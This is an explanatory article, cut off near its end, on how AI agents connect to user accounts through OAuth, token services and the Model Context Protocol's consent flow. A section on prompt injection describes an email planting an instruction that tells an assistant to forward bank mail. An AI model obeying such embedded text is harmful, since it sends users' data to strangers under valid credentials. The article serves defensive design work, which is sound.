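# OAuth connections for AI agents: browser consent, stored tokens and connection identifiers

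## OAuth, access tokens and agents that use tools

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account at another company without sharing the password. When a calendar app offers to import events from a mail account and the browser opens the mail company's own page to ask for permission, the app is usually using OAuth. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, published OAuth 2.0 in 2012, and developers of AI agents have since adopted it. An agent is a language model together with the software that carries out the actions the model proposes. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) points out that an agent requesting outside data acts as a client application like any other.

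OAuth produces an access token, a string that the software sends with each request to the account. (It is unrelated to the "tokens" into which a language model splits text.) Many agents never hold this string. A separate token service stores it, and the agent gets only an identifier for the stored connection. How much this improves safety depends on what a token can do and on what an agent can do without one.

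### The problem of the shared password

Before OAuth, a person who wanted a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site had to give the printing service her username and password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The printing service has to store the password for later use, typically in clear text. It can access far more of the account than it needs, and the owner cannot set a time limit. She also cannot revoke only the printing service's access, because changing the password locks out every other service that used the old one. A thief who breaks into any of these services gets the password and all the data it protects.

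OAuth gives each service its own credential instead. Hardt distinguishes four roles. The resource owner is the user, who can grant access. The client is the software that requests access, here the printing service, not the customer or the browser. The authorization server checks who the user is, gets her approval and issues tokens. The resource server holds the photos and accepts the tokens. One company often runs both servers and can be called the "provider". With an agent, the client is usually the application the user signs in to, or a token service working for it.

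### The authorization code flow

Before anyone uses the application, the developer registers it with the authorization server and supplies a redirect address, the web address where the server will send users back. The server assigns a client ID, a public string that identifies the application. An application that runs on a secure server also gets a client secret, which works like a password for the application. Software installed on a phone or running in a browser cannot keep a secret, because anyone can extract it from their own copy. Hardt calls software that can keep a secret a confidential client and software that cannot a public client.

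OAuth 2.0 allows several ways of obtaining a token. The one that matters for connecting an agent to a person's account is the authorization code flow. Suppose Ana wants an assistant to search her mail:

1. The application sends Ana's browser to the authorization server. The link carries the client ID, the redirect address, the permissions the application wants and a random value named `state`.
2. The server checks that this is Ana, through a login or an existing session, and shows her a consent screen with the application's name and the permissions. If she types a password, she types it here, on the provider's page.
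3. Ana agrees. The server sends her browser back to the redirect address with an authorization code and the same `state` value.
4. The application sends the code directly to the authorization server, along with its client secret. The server replies with an access token and, if it chooses, a refresh token.
5. The application attaches the access token to its requests for mail. The resource server checks that the token is valid, that it has not expired and that it covers the request, and returns the messages.
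6. When the access token expires, the application sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token.

Steps 3 and 4 use a code so that the access token can travel directly between servers and never pass through Ana's browser. Anything that passes through a browser can end up in the browsing history or in the headers that the browser sends to other sites. A code can leak this way too, but it is of little use to a thief because Hardt recommends a lifetime of at most ten minutes, allows a single use, and requires a confidential client to authenticate itself before the server will exchange the code for a token. OAuth 2.0 also had a shortcut, the implicit grant, which put the access token in the redirect itself. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) advises against it because such tokens leak and thieves can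 replay them. It also bans another old option, in which the user typed her password into the client.

Step 6 makes OAuth suitable for an agent that works overnight. In Hardt's sample response the access token lasts an hour, but the application can use a refresh token to keep renewing it while Ana sleeps, without showing her another screen. The application sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, never to the resource server, and cannot use it to obtain wider permissions than Ana originally granted. A refresh token is still more valuable to a thief than an access token. Lodderstedt and colleagues call refresh tokens an attractive target because they represent the full access that the user granted to a client, whereas an access token may carry only part of that access for a short time. A thief who steals a refresh token from a confidential client should also need the client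 secret, since the server has to check that the token belongs to the client presenting it.

### What each safeguard protects

The server uses the client ID to look up the application's registration, but the ID provides no protection by itself. The registered application uses the client secret to prove its identity when it redeems a code or a refresh token. The secret doesn't protect against a mistake or a break-in at the application itself.

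The server sends the code to the redirect address. If an attacker can substitute his own address, the server will send him Ana's code after she approves a genuine request. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore require the server to compare the address in the request with the registered one character by character. The only exception is for port numbers when an installed app receives the reply on the user's own machine. Looser matching, such as by pattern, can allow addresses that the developer never meant to accept.

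The `state` value ties the end of the flow to the browser session that began it. Without it, an attacker can start a flow with his own account, stop before the last redirect and get Ana's browser to follow that redirect instead. The application then connects Ana's session to the attacker's account, and he can read whatever she saves there. Hardt gives the example of a victim who stores her bank details in a resource the attacker controls. An application that puts an unguessable value in the first request and records which browser it belongs to will detect that the returned value does not match. Attackers have also found ways to do the reverse, connecting the victim's account to the attacker's session.

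PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange, pronounced "pixy") protects the code on its way back. Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal (2015), in *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients*, designed it for phones, where a malicious app could register itself for the same kind of redirect address as an honest one and catch the code. They report that attackers had done this in practice. With PKCE the client invents a fresh random string for every flow, the code verifier, 43 to 128 characters long. It sends only a hash of that string in step 1:

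`code_challenge = BASE64URL(SHA256(code_verifier))`

The server stores this challenge with the code. In step 4, the client sends the verifier, and the server hashes it and refuses the exchange if the hash doesn't match the challenge. SHA-256 is a one-way function, so someone who has seen both the challenge and the code cannot produce the verifier.

PKCE turned out to help confidential clients too. An attacker who has stolen Ana's code can start his own session with the honest application and insert her code into it. The client secret doesn't stop him, because the application presents it for him. PKCE does, because the verifier from his session doesn't match her code. Lodderstedt and colleagues require PKCE for public clients and recommend it for confidential ones. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice*, a draft by Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues (2025), extends their advice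 to threats that researchers have found since.

A token's scopes limit what it can do. A scope is a named permission, such as reading mail, and an application can request several at once. The authorization server may grant less than the application asked for. Each provider names its own scopes and decides what each one covers, so an application can't restrict a token more narrowly than those scopes allow. If the narrowest scope available is "read mail", a token requested to find one invoice can also read every other message in the mailbox.

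Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use in the same way (Jones and Hardt, 2012, in the bearer-token companion to *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*). The caller usually sends the word `Bearer` followed by the token in a web request header, and does not have to prove anything else. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend newer schemes that tie the token to a cryptographic key, so that a stolen copy fails without the key. These schemes do not help if the thief controls the client and can use the key as well.

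Nearly all of these measures concern getting the token to the right client and keeping it there. The resource server can check whether a valid request falls within the token's scope, but not whether Ana wanted that particular request. This gap is tolerable with conventional software because pressing a button clearly signals what the user intends, and the program does what its developer wrote for that button. South contrasts this with agents, which must infer the user's intention from free text, documents or recordings and then decide which requests to make.

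### How a model calls a tool

A language model produces text and cannot open a mailbox by itself. To let it act, a developer writes tools, which are ordinary functions that often do little more than call a provider's existing web API. The surrounding software describes each tool's name, purpose and inputs in the model's context, the text from which the model computes its next output. Developers can define tools separately for each product or offer them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that AI applications use to call tools on outside servers.

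When Ana asks for last month's invoice from her landlord, the model may emit a structured request such as

`{"tool": "search_mail", "query": "invoice landlord"}`

This is still only text. Other software parses it, checks that the tool exists, and runs the function, which sends a web request to the mail host with the access token in its header. The software then adds the reply to the context as text. The model reads the messages and either answers Ana or emits another request. A single instruction can lead to many of these cycles. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into retrieval tools, which fetch information, and execution tools, which change something, such as by sending an email or running a command. An agent with both kinds can read a stranger's message and act on it in the next step.

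The model does not need the token during this cycle. It chooses the tool and the inputs, and conventional code adds the credential. A developer can therefore keep the token out of the model's context without limiting what the agent can do.

### Where a token could end up

Some developers paste the access token into the prompt and tell the model to use it, because this is a quick way to get an agent working. The token then becomes part of the conversation. Applications commonly save conversations and send the earlier messages to the model again at each turn, so they send the token again too, often to a different company that hosts the model. Hardt allows only the authorization server, the intended resource servers and the client to share an access token, so on a strict reading the first prompt containing the token already breaks that rule.

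Useful features can create further copies of a token. Logs record prompts and tool calls so that engineers can trace failures. Jones and Hardt warned in 2012 that tokens placed in web addresses were very likely to end up in logs, and an agent's logs can contain much more than addresses. Some agents keep a memory across sessions, so a token saved because it looked useful can reappear in an unrelated task days later. A coding agent may hardcode the token in a script, which may then be added to a shared repository.

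A token stored in an environment variable, a named setting that the operating system passes to a running program, starts outside the context. But if the agent can run commands on that machine, one command that prints these settings copies the token into a tool result, and so into the context. Anyone who finds one of these copies can use it until the token expires or someone revokes it.

### Prompt injection

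An outsider can also reach the account through the agent by prompt injection, which means putting text in material the model reads to make it follow the outsider's instructions. Kim and colleagues distinguish direct injection, in which the attacker controls part of the agent's input, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants the text somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page or a document. A mailbox suits indirect injection because anyone who knows the address can put text into it. A message to Ana might contain, below an ordinary invoice, a sentence telling any assistant to forward her bank correspondence to another address.

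A model may obey the stranger's email because the developer's rules, Ana's request and the email all reach it as one sequence of text, and it computes its next output from the whole sequence. Developers mark where each part begins, and model companies train their models to distrust instructions in tool results. These measures make attacks succeed less often but do not rule them out. Database programmers largely solved a similar problem by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no equally firm separation, and it is not obvious what one would look like. Users sometimes want the model to take instructions from an email, as when Ana writes "do what Marta asks in her last email". Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, conclude that guardrails written into the prompt cannot reliably prevent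 injection once an agent has powerful tools.

The attacker does not need Ana's token, and the sentence planted in her mailbox contains no request for it. If the model emits a request to forward the bank correspondence, the software attaches Ana's valid token, as it did for the search, and the mail host receives a properly authorized request.

Designers of these systems disagree about how to make them safe. Some rely on hiding the token from the agent, because an agent that never receives it cannot leak it. Others would issue tokens that expire soon, grant little access and identify the agent as the party using them, so that a thief has less to gain. Still others would limit what the agent can do by checking each call before it runs, because an agent under an outsider's influence can do harm with a token it has never seen.

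## From browser consent to connection identifier, step by step

In the ordinary OAuth flow, one program does all of the client's work, but many agent products split it between two. The application that Ana signs in to starts the flow and later requests her mail. A token service, often run by another company, exchanges the authorization code for tokens and stores them.

*Back to the Future*, a talk by Luo, Wang and colleagues at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, explained how the application and the token service coordinate. It defines a connection as a handle for an OAuth token that one tool issued to one agent for one user, written as the triple (tool, agent, user). In the talk, "tool" means an outside service such as Dropbox or Outlook, and "agent" means the developer's whole product, including its server as well as the model and the software that runs its tool calls.

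### From automation platforms to agents

The design is older than today's agents. Automation platforms such as Microsoft's Power Automate let people link their accounts into automated workflows, for example to save every mail attachment to a file store. Such a platform needs tokens for many providers. According to Luo and colleagues, a handful of large companies ran these platforms and stored their own users' tokens. Each company controlled the whole OAuth client, so it could mostly follow the standard.

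Microsoft also runs token storage as a service that several products share. Power Automate and Azure Logic Apps use Credential Manager, formerly Azure Token Store. Chatbots built with Azure AI Bot Service or Copilot Studio use the Bot Framework Token Service. The design was already in use by 2018, when Microsoft published a security advisory about the Azure store.

Agent platforms brought in many more developers, each building an agent for their own customers. Each agent needs tokens for the services those customers use, such as mail, files and calendars. OAuth code is easy to get wrong, so the platforms offer to run it for developers. But the OAuth standards do not cover how an application should coordinate with a separate token service, so vendors have created their own protocols.

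An alternative design uses OAuth twice, which Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) call brokered OAuth in *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems*. The token service is a client of the provider and also acts as an authorization server for the application. It issues the application a second token for each user, which the application has to store and refresh, so the developer still has much of the original work. The connection design avoids the second token. The paper describes it as a single flow that produces a single token, with the token service as the only OAuth client.

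### The connection record

In its simplest form, the record has five fields: a connection identifier, a tool ID, an agent ID, a user ID and the token. The application stores the connection identifier instead of the token, and the token service uses that identifier to look up the record.

Luo and colleagues call the identifier non-secret. A bearer token works for anyone who holds it, but the token service acts on a connection identifier only if the request also carries the application's API key, a secret the service issued to the developer. Someone who finds only the identifier in a log therefore can't use it to read Ana's mail. If the API key leaks, though, whoever finds it may be able to use the connections of all the application's users.

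Real records hold more. *Get connection & credentials (deprecated)* describes the record kept by Nango, a company that sells ready-made integrations to developers. (Nango has since moved the request to a new address.) The record includes the connection's identifier, the times it was created, updated and last fetched, a list of errors, and the name of the connector, which is Nango's configuration for one provider. It also includes the credentials, which are an access token and, where the provider supplies them, an expiry time and a refresh token. Nango has deprecated the dedicated field for the end user, so an application that uses Nango has to note which connection is Ana's, either in a tag attached to the connection or in its own database.

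Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an agent-hosting product from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, doesn't use a separate connection identifier. Its token service, AgentCore Identity, stores the provider's token under the agent's and user's identities, according to *Step 3*, an AWS tutorial from the product's 2025 preview. The agent presents an encrypted token that contains both identities. AWS's *GetResourceOauth2Token* describes a request that includes this encrypted token, the connector's name and the scopes, but has no field for a connection identifier. The agent does therefore hold a token, but it is for AWS's service rather than Ana's mail host.

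### Before consent

Suppose Ana asks her assistant about her mail before connecting her account. The application's server calls the token service at an endpoint that Luo and colleagues label `/AddConnection`, sending the tool ID, a user ID for Ana and its API key. The key proves which developer is calling, but the token service can't verify the user ID because Ana has no account with it. It has to rely on the application to name the right person.

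The token service creates a placeholder connection with no token in it, then generates the OAuth `state` value and ties it to the placeholder. It returns the connection identifier and the address of the provider's consent page. Because `state` is tied to the connection rather than to Ana's browser session, the connection could be linked to the wrong person's account.

The application now has to get the consent address to Ana's browser. This takes planning because the agent may be running on a server without a screen and may discover only halfway through a task that it needs her permission. AWS's *Obtain OAuth 2.0 access token* has sample code for three methods. The agent can include the address in the reply it is streaming to the application, notify the application through a callback, or store the address where the application will look for it. The Model Context Protocol also has a feature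 for sending a user to such a page.

### During consent

Ana opens the address and approves access on the mail company's usual consent page. The redirect address belongs to the token service, so the code and the `state` value go there. The token service uses `state` to find the placeholder, exchanges the code for tokens and saves them under the connection, so the application doesn't handle the code or the tokens.

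AgentCore Identity adds a check before it collects the token. According to AWS's *OAuth 2.0 authorization URL session binding*, the service first redirects Ana's browser to a page of the application. The application reads its session cookie, confirms that the signed-in user is the one who started the request, and calls `CompleteResourceTokenAuth`. The service fetches and stores the token only after this call. If the users do not match, the application does not make the call, and the service never collects the token. The consent URL expires after ten minutes.

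### Retrieving the token or relaying the call

Once the connection holds a token, the application can use it in two ways, and they differ in which software receives the access token.

In token retrieval, the application sends the connection identifier and its API key to the token service, which returns the current access token. The application then calls the mail host directly. The provider, the token service and the application all handle the token, but it does not reach the model as long as the application's code keeps it out of the context.

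In a proxied call, the application sends its request to the token service rather than directly to the provider. Nango's *Proxy requests* shows such a request with the API key, connector name and connection identifier in its headers. Nango looks up the credentials, attaches them, forwards the request to the provider and returns the reply, so only Nango and the provider handle the access token.

Each method has drawbacks. An application that retrieves a token can keep using it until it expires, even after the connection is deleted. The token service also has no record of what the application does with the token. With proxied calls, every request passes through the service, which can log or refuse it. But the contents of Ana's messages also pass through the service, and if it goes down, the assistant cannot reach her mail.

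### Refresh, expiry and revocation

Access tokens usually last one to two hours, according to AWS, and some providers issue a refresh token only on request. To request one through AgentCore, a developer must add `access_type=offline` to the parameters for Google or `offline_access` to the scopes for Microsoft. If the developer forgets the Google setting, the connection works at first, but Ana has to give consent again about an hour later.

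Token services refresh access tokens early to avoid failures mid-task. When an application requests a token that has expired or will expire within 15 minutes, Nango refreshes it. Nango also refreshes every connection at least once every 24 hours, because some providers cancel unused refresh tokens. If a connection fails to refresh for three days in a row, Nango stops its automatic attempts, and the usual fix is to ask the user to consent again.

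What happens to the old refresh token depends on the provider. Under Hardt's OAuth 2.0 standard, the authorization server may send a new refresh token with the new access token, and if it does, the client must discard the old one. In *Refreshing an access token*, a thread on Okta's forum, a developer posting as cat noticed that Okta's server returned no new refresh token, and the reply pointed out that the standard makes one optional. The tutorial *Refresh Tokens* explains that a client can keep using its refresh token if it receives no replacement. Authlete, which makes software for authorization servers, lists four options for a used refresh token. The server can keep it valid, with or without restarting its lifetime, or replace it with a new one that has either a full lifetime or the time the old one had left.

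Replacing the refresh token at every use, called rotation, helps a provider detect theft. If a thief and the rightful client both hold a copy, one of them will eventually present a refresh token that the other has already used. The server can't determine which one is the thief, so it may cancel the newest token as well and make the user consent again.

Rotation causes problems for agents because they often run several jobs at once. Scalekit's *How to Build Production-Ready Secure AI Agents*, an article by another vendor of token services, describes two background workers that both find the access token has expired. Worker A sends the refresh token to the provider and receives a new pair. Worker B, which had already read the record, sends the same refresh token. The provider detects the reuse and cancels the tokens that worker A has just received. Both workers now hold useless credentials,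 and the user has to authorize the agent again. According to Scalekit, Slack rotates refresh tokens at every use, while Google does not by default. If the provider doesn't rotate them, the second request usually does no damage.

The workers can also lose the token when they save it. Nango's *How to handle concurrency with OAuth token refreshes* describes how the process that finishes last may overwrite a good token with an expired one. In the worst case, the application loses its only valid refresh token.

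The common remedy is a lock that lets one process refresh a connection while the others wait for the result. Nango uses one, and *Race Condition Prevention*, a guide from the business spending card company Pleo, recommends one to developers who connect to its accounts. WorkOS's *OAuth token refresh has a race condition* (2026) argues for a conditional write rather than a lock shared between servers. A conditional write saves a change only if the record still holds the value the process started from, so a slow process cannot overwrite a newer token. But if the condition applies only when the process saves its result, both requests still reach the provider, and a provider that rotates refresh tokens may still cancel the connection. Locks normally expire after a while in case their holder has crashed, so a process that is merely slow can lose its lock before it finishes.

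Providers can also reduce the problem. In *Implementation questions around refresh token rotation*, a contributor to the OAuth working group's mailing list recommended that an authorization server keep the old refresh token valid until it sees the client use the new one. Having two valid refresh tokens for a time is slightly less secure, but a lost reply or a faulty update no longer disconnects the user.

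These problems are a practical reason to use a central token service. If the service does all the refreshing, only its vendor has to solve the concurrency problem, rather than every application developer. This benefit disappears if an application also requests the refresh token and renews access itself.

Revocation needs different handling from expiry. Ana can withdraw the assistant's access on the mail company's settings page at any time, and the token service may not be notified. AWS warns that the tokens it returns are "not guaranteed to be valid", because AgentCore cannot detect a revocation on the provider's side. The first sign of it is the mail host refusing the agent's request. The agent can then set `forceAuthentication`, which clears the stored refresh token and starts a new consent flow. Scalekit advises developers to distinguish revocation errors from expiry errors and to stop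 the agent's work on that account after a revocation, since retrying cannot succeed and may lead the provider to lock the account.

### One request for today's unread mail

Suppose Ana has not connected her mailbox yet and types "Summarise today's unread mail" into the assistant. The names and endpoints below are invented, but the consent steps follow the pattern Luo and colleagues describe, and the request for mail is a proxied call like Nango's.

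1. Browser to application: Ana's question, with the cookie for her session.
2. Application to model: the question and the descriptions of the available tools.
3. Model to application: `{"tool": "list_mail", "unread": true, "date": "today"}`
4. Application to token service, because its database shows no mail connection for Ana: `POST /connections`, with the API key and `{"connector": "mail", "user": "ana-417"}`
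5. Token service to application: the identifier `conn-82` and a consent address at the mail host ending in `/authorize?client_id=assistant&scope=mail.read&state=k3v9`
6. Application to browser: a button that opens the consent address.
7. Browser to provider: a request for the consent page, followed by Ana's login and her approval.
8. Provider to token service, by way of the browser: `GET /callback?code=p5t2&state=k3v9`
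9. Token service to provider: `POST /token`, with the code, the client ID and the client secret.
10. Provider to token service: `{"access_token": "AT-1", "refresh_token": "RT-1", "expires_in": 3600}`. The token service saves both tokens under `conn-82` and sends the browser back to the application.
11. Application to token service: `GET /proxy/messages?unread=true&date=today`, with the API key and the header `Connection-Id: conn-82`
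12. Token service to provider: `GET /messages?unread=true&date=today`, with the header `Authorization: Bearer AT-1`
13. Provider to token service, and from there to the application: the unread messages.
14. Application to model: the text of the messages, added to the context.
15. Model to application, and from there to the browser: the summary.

With token retrieval, steps 11 to 13 change. The application sends `GET /connections/conn-82` with its API key, receives `AT-1`, and calls the mail host directly. If Ana asks the same question tomorrow, both methods skip steps 4 to 10. The access token will have expired overnight, so the token service exchanges `RT-1` for a new one without using her browser.

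| | Browser | Application | Token service | Model | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's question | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No, only the search for unread mail |
| Her mail password, if she types it | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Authorization code | Yes, in the redirect | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Access token | No | Only with token retrieval | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refresh token | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
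| Connection identifier | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Application's API key | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Text of the unread messages | No, only the summary | Yes | Only with proxied calls | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries depend on the developer's choices. Nango leaves the refresh token out of its reply by default but includes it if the application asks. A developer could also let the model supply the connection identifier as an input. The identifier is not secret, but the model's output would then determine whose mailbox the application opens. It is safer for ordinary code to look up `conn-82` from Ana's session.

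The model sees none of the credentials and all of the mail. This is true of both methods.

### What "the agent never sees the token" means in current products

Scalekit says that "the agent never sees a token", and other vendors make similar promises. This could mean that the token is kept from the model, from the code that runs the model's tool calls, or from the entire application. Each vendor's documentation shows which of these applies to its product.

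Auth0, a company that provides login systems, calls its token service Token Vault. In Auth0's *Calling APIs with Token Vault*, the application receives an Auth0 token when the user signs in, exchanges it for the provider's access token, and then calls the provider itself. Auth0 promises that the front end and the end user will not be given the provider's tokens, and that the application will not have to store them. The application's server still handles the access token, because it needs one to make the call. To get it, the application presents proof that a particular user logged in, whereas a Nango customer presents the developer's key and names a connection.

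AgentCore Identity gives the access token to the agent's own code. The developer marks a function as needing a token, and AWS's software passes the token to the function as an argument called `access_token`. The sample function in AWS's preview tutorial only printed the token on the screen. The model doesn't receive the token unless the function returns it or writes it where the model will read it. According to AWS's documentation, a single call, `GetResourceOauth2Token`, returns a consent address if the user still has to agree and an access token if she already has.

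AWS also offers AgentCore Gateway, which makes calls on the agent's behalf. Some types of gateway target can use access that a user has granted through an authorization code flow. A developer at the Japanese firm Classmethod built an agent that reaches GitHub, Slack and Google Calendar this way. So an agent that uses AgentCore may or may not handle tokens in its own code.

Scalekit relays calls for the agent, which calls `execute_tool` with a connected-account identifier, a tool name and the tool's inputs. Scalekit then finds the credential and carries out the call. Kong, which sells API gateways, released a product of this type in November 2026, also named Token Vault. *Kong launches Token Vault to secure AI agent access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the agent authenticates under its own identity, and the product supplies the credential for the downstream system when the agent makes an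 authorized request.

| Product | What the caller presents | What it gets back | Who receives the access token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auth0 Token Vault | An Auth0 token issued for the user | The provider's access token | The application |
| AWS AgentCore Identity | A token naming the agent and user, the connector and the scopes | The provider's access token or a consent address | The agent's code |
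| Nango, credentials request | API key, connector and connection identifier | The connection record, including the access token | The application |
| Nango, proxy | API key, connector and connection identifier | The provider's reply | Nothing outside Nango and the provider |
| Scalekit | Connected-account identifier, tool name and inputs | The result of the call | Nothing outside Scalekit and the provider |
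| Kong Token Vault | The agent's own identity and its request | The downstream system's reply | Nothing outside Kong's product and that system |

All of these products can keep the token from the model, but only those that relay calls keep it from the agent's code. Even then, other parts of the application may be able to get it. Nango can either relay calls or return the token, and an API key's permissions determine whether its holder can read credentials. If the key an application uses for relayed calls also has that permission, any software that obtains the key can request the access token directly, including an agent that can run commands on the same server.

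## How the Model Context Protocol sends consent to the browser

Each token service has its own way of telling an application that the user still has to consent, so a developer who wants tools from ten companies may have to write the consent step ten times. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, standardizes this step so that an application can send its users to the consent page of any MCP server.

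An MCP client is the part of an application that sends tool calls, and an MCP server is the program that receives and carries out those calls. Suppose Ana's assistant now reaches her mail through an MCP server at `mcp.example.com`, which belongs to a company other than her mail host. In this setup, the MCP server does the work of the token service.

### Two separate authorizations

This arrangement needs two grants of access. MCP authorization lets the client use the MCP server. Ana logs in, and the client receives an access token for that server. Third-party authorization lets the MCP server use Ana's mailbox. She consents on the mail host's page, and the MCP server, acting as the OAuth client, receives tokens from the mail host.

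| | MCP authorization | Third-party authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains access | The MCP client | The MCP server |
| What it can reach | The MCP server's tools | Ana's mailbox |
| Who holds the access token | The MCP client | The MCP server |

The specification has used OAuth for MCP authorization since March 2025, but for another eight months it had no standard way to begin third-party authorization. *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* (Barbettini and Dawson, 2025) proposed one that July. It warned that without a standard way, MCP server developers had to improvise, for example by asking users to type API keys into a form that the client displays.

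### Why the server may not forward the client's token

MCP's rules forbid two shortcuts that would avoid the separate consent flow, under the name token passthrough. The MCP server may not forward the client's token to the mail host, and the client may not obtain a mail token itself and send it with each tool call. Barbettini (2026), in the conference talk *URL Elicitation deep dive*, rejected both because the MCP server "is not a magical tunnel" between the client and the provider.

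The ban follows from the idea that each access token has an audience, the service meant to accept it. Since June 2025, the specification has required servers to check that the tokens they receive were meant for them. Forwarding works only if some service skips this check. If the mail host accepted tokens meant for `mcp.example.com`, anyone who broke into that server could use the tokens it received at the mail host. If the MCP server accepted mail tokens, any other app with access to Ana's mail could call the server's tools in her name. Forwarding would also make the mail host's records misleading, because they would show the client's token on requests the MCP server made.

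Barbettini and Dawson considered letting the client run the provider's OAuth flow, but rejected this because it would turn the MCP server into a passthrough. Their argument assumes the ban on passthrough, so the justification for the ban has to come from the audience problem. The ban also makes the MCP server a more attractive target, because the server ends up storing the mail tokens of all its users.

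### URL mode in the November 2025 specification

In MCP, elicitation means a server asking the user for something through the client. The first version, in June 2025, used forms. The server lists the fields it wants, and the client displays them and returns the answers. Because the client handles those answers, servers may not use forms to ask for passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment details. URL mode, added to the specification on 25 November 2025, sends the user to a web page instead. Barbettini and Dawson had considered a feature for OAuth alone but chose a general one that also covers API keys and payments.

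A client has to declare that it supports URL mode before a server may use it. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025), a request from Ana's server could contain these fields:

`{"mode": "url", "elicitationId": "e-519", "url": "https://mcp.example.com/connect?elicitationId=e-519", "message": "Connect your mailbox to search it."}`

The `message` shows Ana why the server needs her, and the client and server can use the `elicitationId` to refer to this request later. The client returns `accept` if Ana agrees to open the page, `decline` if she refuses, or `cancel` if she closes the dialog without choosing.

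An `accept` means only that Ana agreed to open the page. She may still close the tab, refuse the mail host's request or leave the page open until tomorrow, and the client cannot detect any of this. Barbettini and Dawson also decided that the server should not hold up the exchange while it waits for her, since consent can take minutes and some users never finish.

The 2025 specification therefore let the server send a completion notice, `notifications/elicitation/complete`, with the same `elicitationId` once it had the tokens. The client could then continue the task. The notice was optional and could get lost, so clients were supposed to give users a button to retry manually.

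A server could also ask for consent by refusing a tool call with error -32042, which carries a list of the pages the user has to visit first. For Ana's mail search, the exchange goes like this:

1. The client sends the `search_mail` call with its token for the MCP server.
2. The MCP server finds no mail tokens for Ana. It records that she needs to consent and returns error -32042 with the address of its connect page.
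3. The client shows Ana the address, and she agrees to open it.
4. The connect page checks that the person in the browser is Ana, and not someone to whom another user forwarded the link, and sends her on to the mail host.
5. Ana consents, and the MCP server collects the mail host's tokens and saves them under her identity.
6. The client repeats the `search_mail` call, and the MCP server calls the mail host with the stored access token.

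The client doesn't need to send a connection identifier in step 6, because the MCP server identifies Ana from the client's token and looks up her mail tokens.

### Security requirements for servers and clients

The Model Context Protocol specification sets four requirements for third-party credentials:

- The credentials must not pass through the MCP client.
- The MCP server must not use the client's credentials at the provider.
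- The user must authorize the MCP server directly, outside the MCP exchange.
- The MCP server must store and manage the provider's tokens.

These requirements bar the client from retrieving the token, so the MCP server has to make every call to the provider. The server's code may still retrieve the token from a commercial token service. Neither Ana nor her assistant can check how carefully `mcp.example.com` stores her tokens.

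The client must show the user the full address, make the domain clear and get her explicit consent before opening the page. It must not fetch the page or any information about it in advance, and it must open the page where neither the client nor the model can inspect the contents or what the user types. On an iPhone, for example, an app may use Apple's `SFSafariViewController`, which keeps the page separate from the app, but not `WKWebView`, which lets the app read it. An assistant that operates Ana's browser for her would undermine this separation, because it can read whatever the browser displays.

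Showing the full address helps only if the user can recognise a false one. Clients should therefore highlight the domain and warn about addresses in Punycode, an encoding for non-Latin letters that attackers use to imitate familiar names. Servers must keep credentials and personal details out of the address. They also must not send a link that opens a protected page without a login, because a malicious client could open it and act as the user.

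### What changed in July 2026

The revision of 28 July 2026 keeps the four requirements but changes how the server's request reaches the client. Barbettini's talk had said servers could send a link at any time. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) allows a server to ask only while handling a request from the client. If Ana's assistant calls `search_mail`, the server can reply that it needs her consent first, but it can't send her a link unprompted. This makes unexpected links less likely, although a malicious server can wait for the next tool call.

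The server now replies with an `InputRequiredResult`, which contains the URL mode request and usually a value called `requestState`. The client asks Ana, then repeats the original call with her answer and an unchanged copy of `requestState`. The server returns her messages if she has finished in the browser; otherwise, it can hold the call open or ask again.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that the revision removes the completion notice and the `elicitationId` because the client now learns the outcome by repeating its call. The revision also removes sessions, so a server that has to remember something between calls gives the client a handle to pass back as a tool argument. It also removes error -32042, which current servers may not send.

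Because `requestState` passes through the client, a server cannot assume that the value it gets back is genuine. According to AWS's *Use elicitation with your AgentCore gateway*, the gateway forwards the value without storing it, and the MCP server must validate it and stop one user from replaying another user's value.

### Which clients support URL mode

Vercel's *Form mode vs URL mode in MCP elicitation* compares ten clients using their documentation, release notes and source code as of August 2026. Most are coding tools or kits for building agents. Vercel makes one of the kits, which it lists as lacking URL mode.

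| Client | Forms | URL mode |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code, OpenAI Codex, Cloudflare Agents SDK | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code | Yes | Documented, but with an open report that it fails |
| Cursor, GitHub Copilot CLI | Yes | Not documented |
| Goose, Vercel AI SDK | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI, Claude.ai | No | No |

Cloudflare's *Agents can respond to MCP elicitation requests* (2026) confirms the entry for its own kit and dates the change to July. Support for URL mode is still too uneven for a server to rely on it alone. A developer whose users have other clients needs another way to get consent, such as a settings page on the server's website.

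Clients have been slower to adopt the July revision itself. Zuplo, which sells API gateways, lists 22 clients and development kits in its *MCP compatibility matrix*, and two of them supported the revision when Zuplo last checked on 31 July. The revision had come out three days earlier, so more may have adopted it since. Servers will need to handle both versions for some time, and AWS's gateway already forwards URL mode requests in either form.

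### Weak authentication in remote MCP servers

URL mode keeps Ana's mail tokens away from the client. But the MCP server will use those tokens for any client that presents a valid token in her name, so her mailbox is only as safe as MCP authorization.

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested how well servers handle authentication. They found 28,715 candidate addresses through FOFA and Shodan, search engines that index machines on the public internet. They sent each address the opening message of an MCP connection, and 7,973 replied as live MCP servers.

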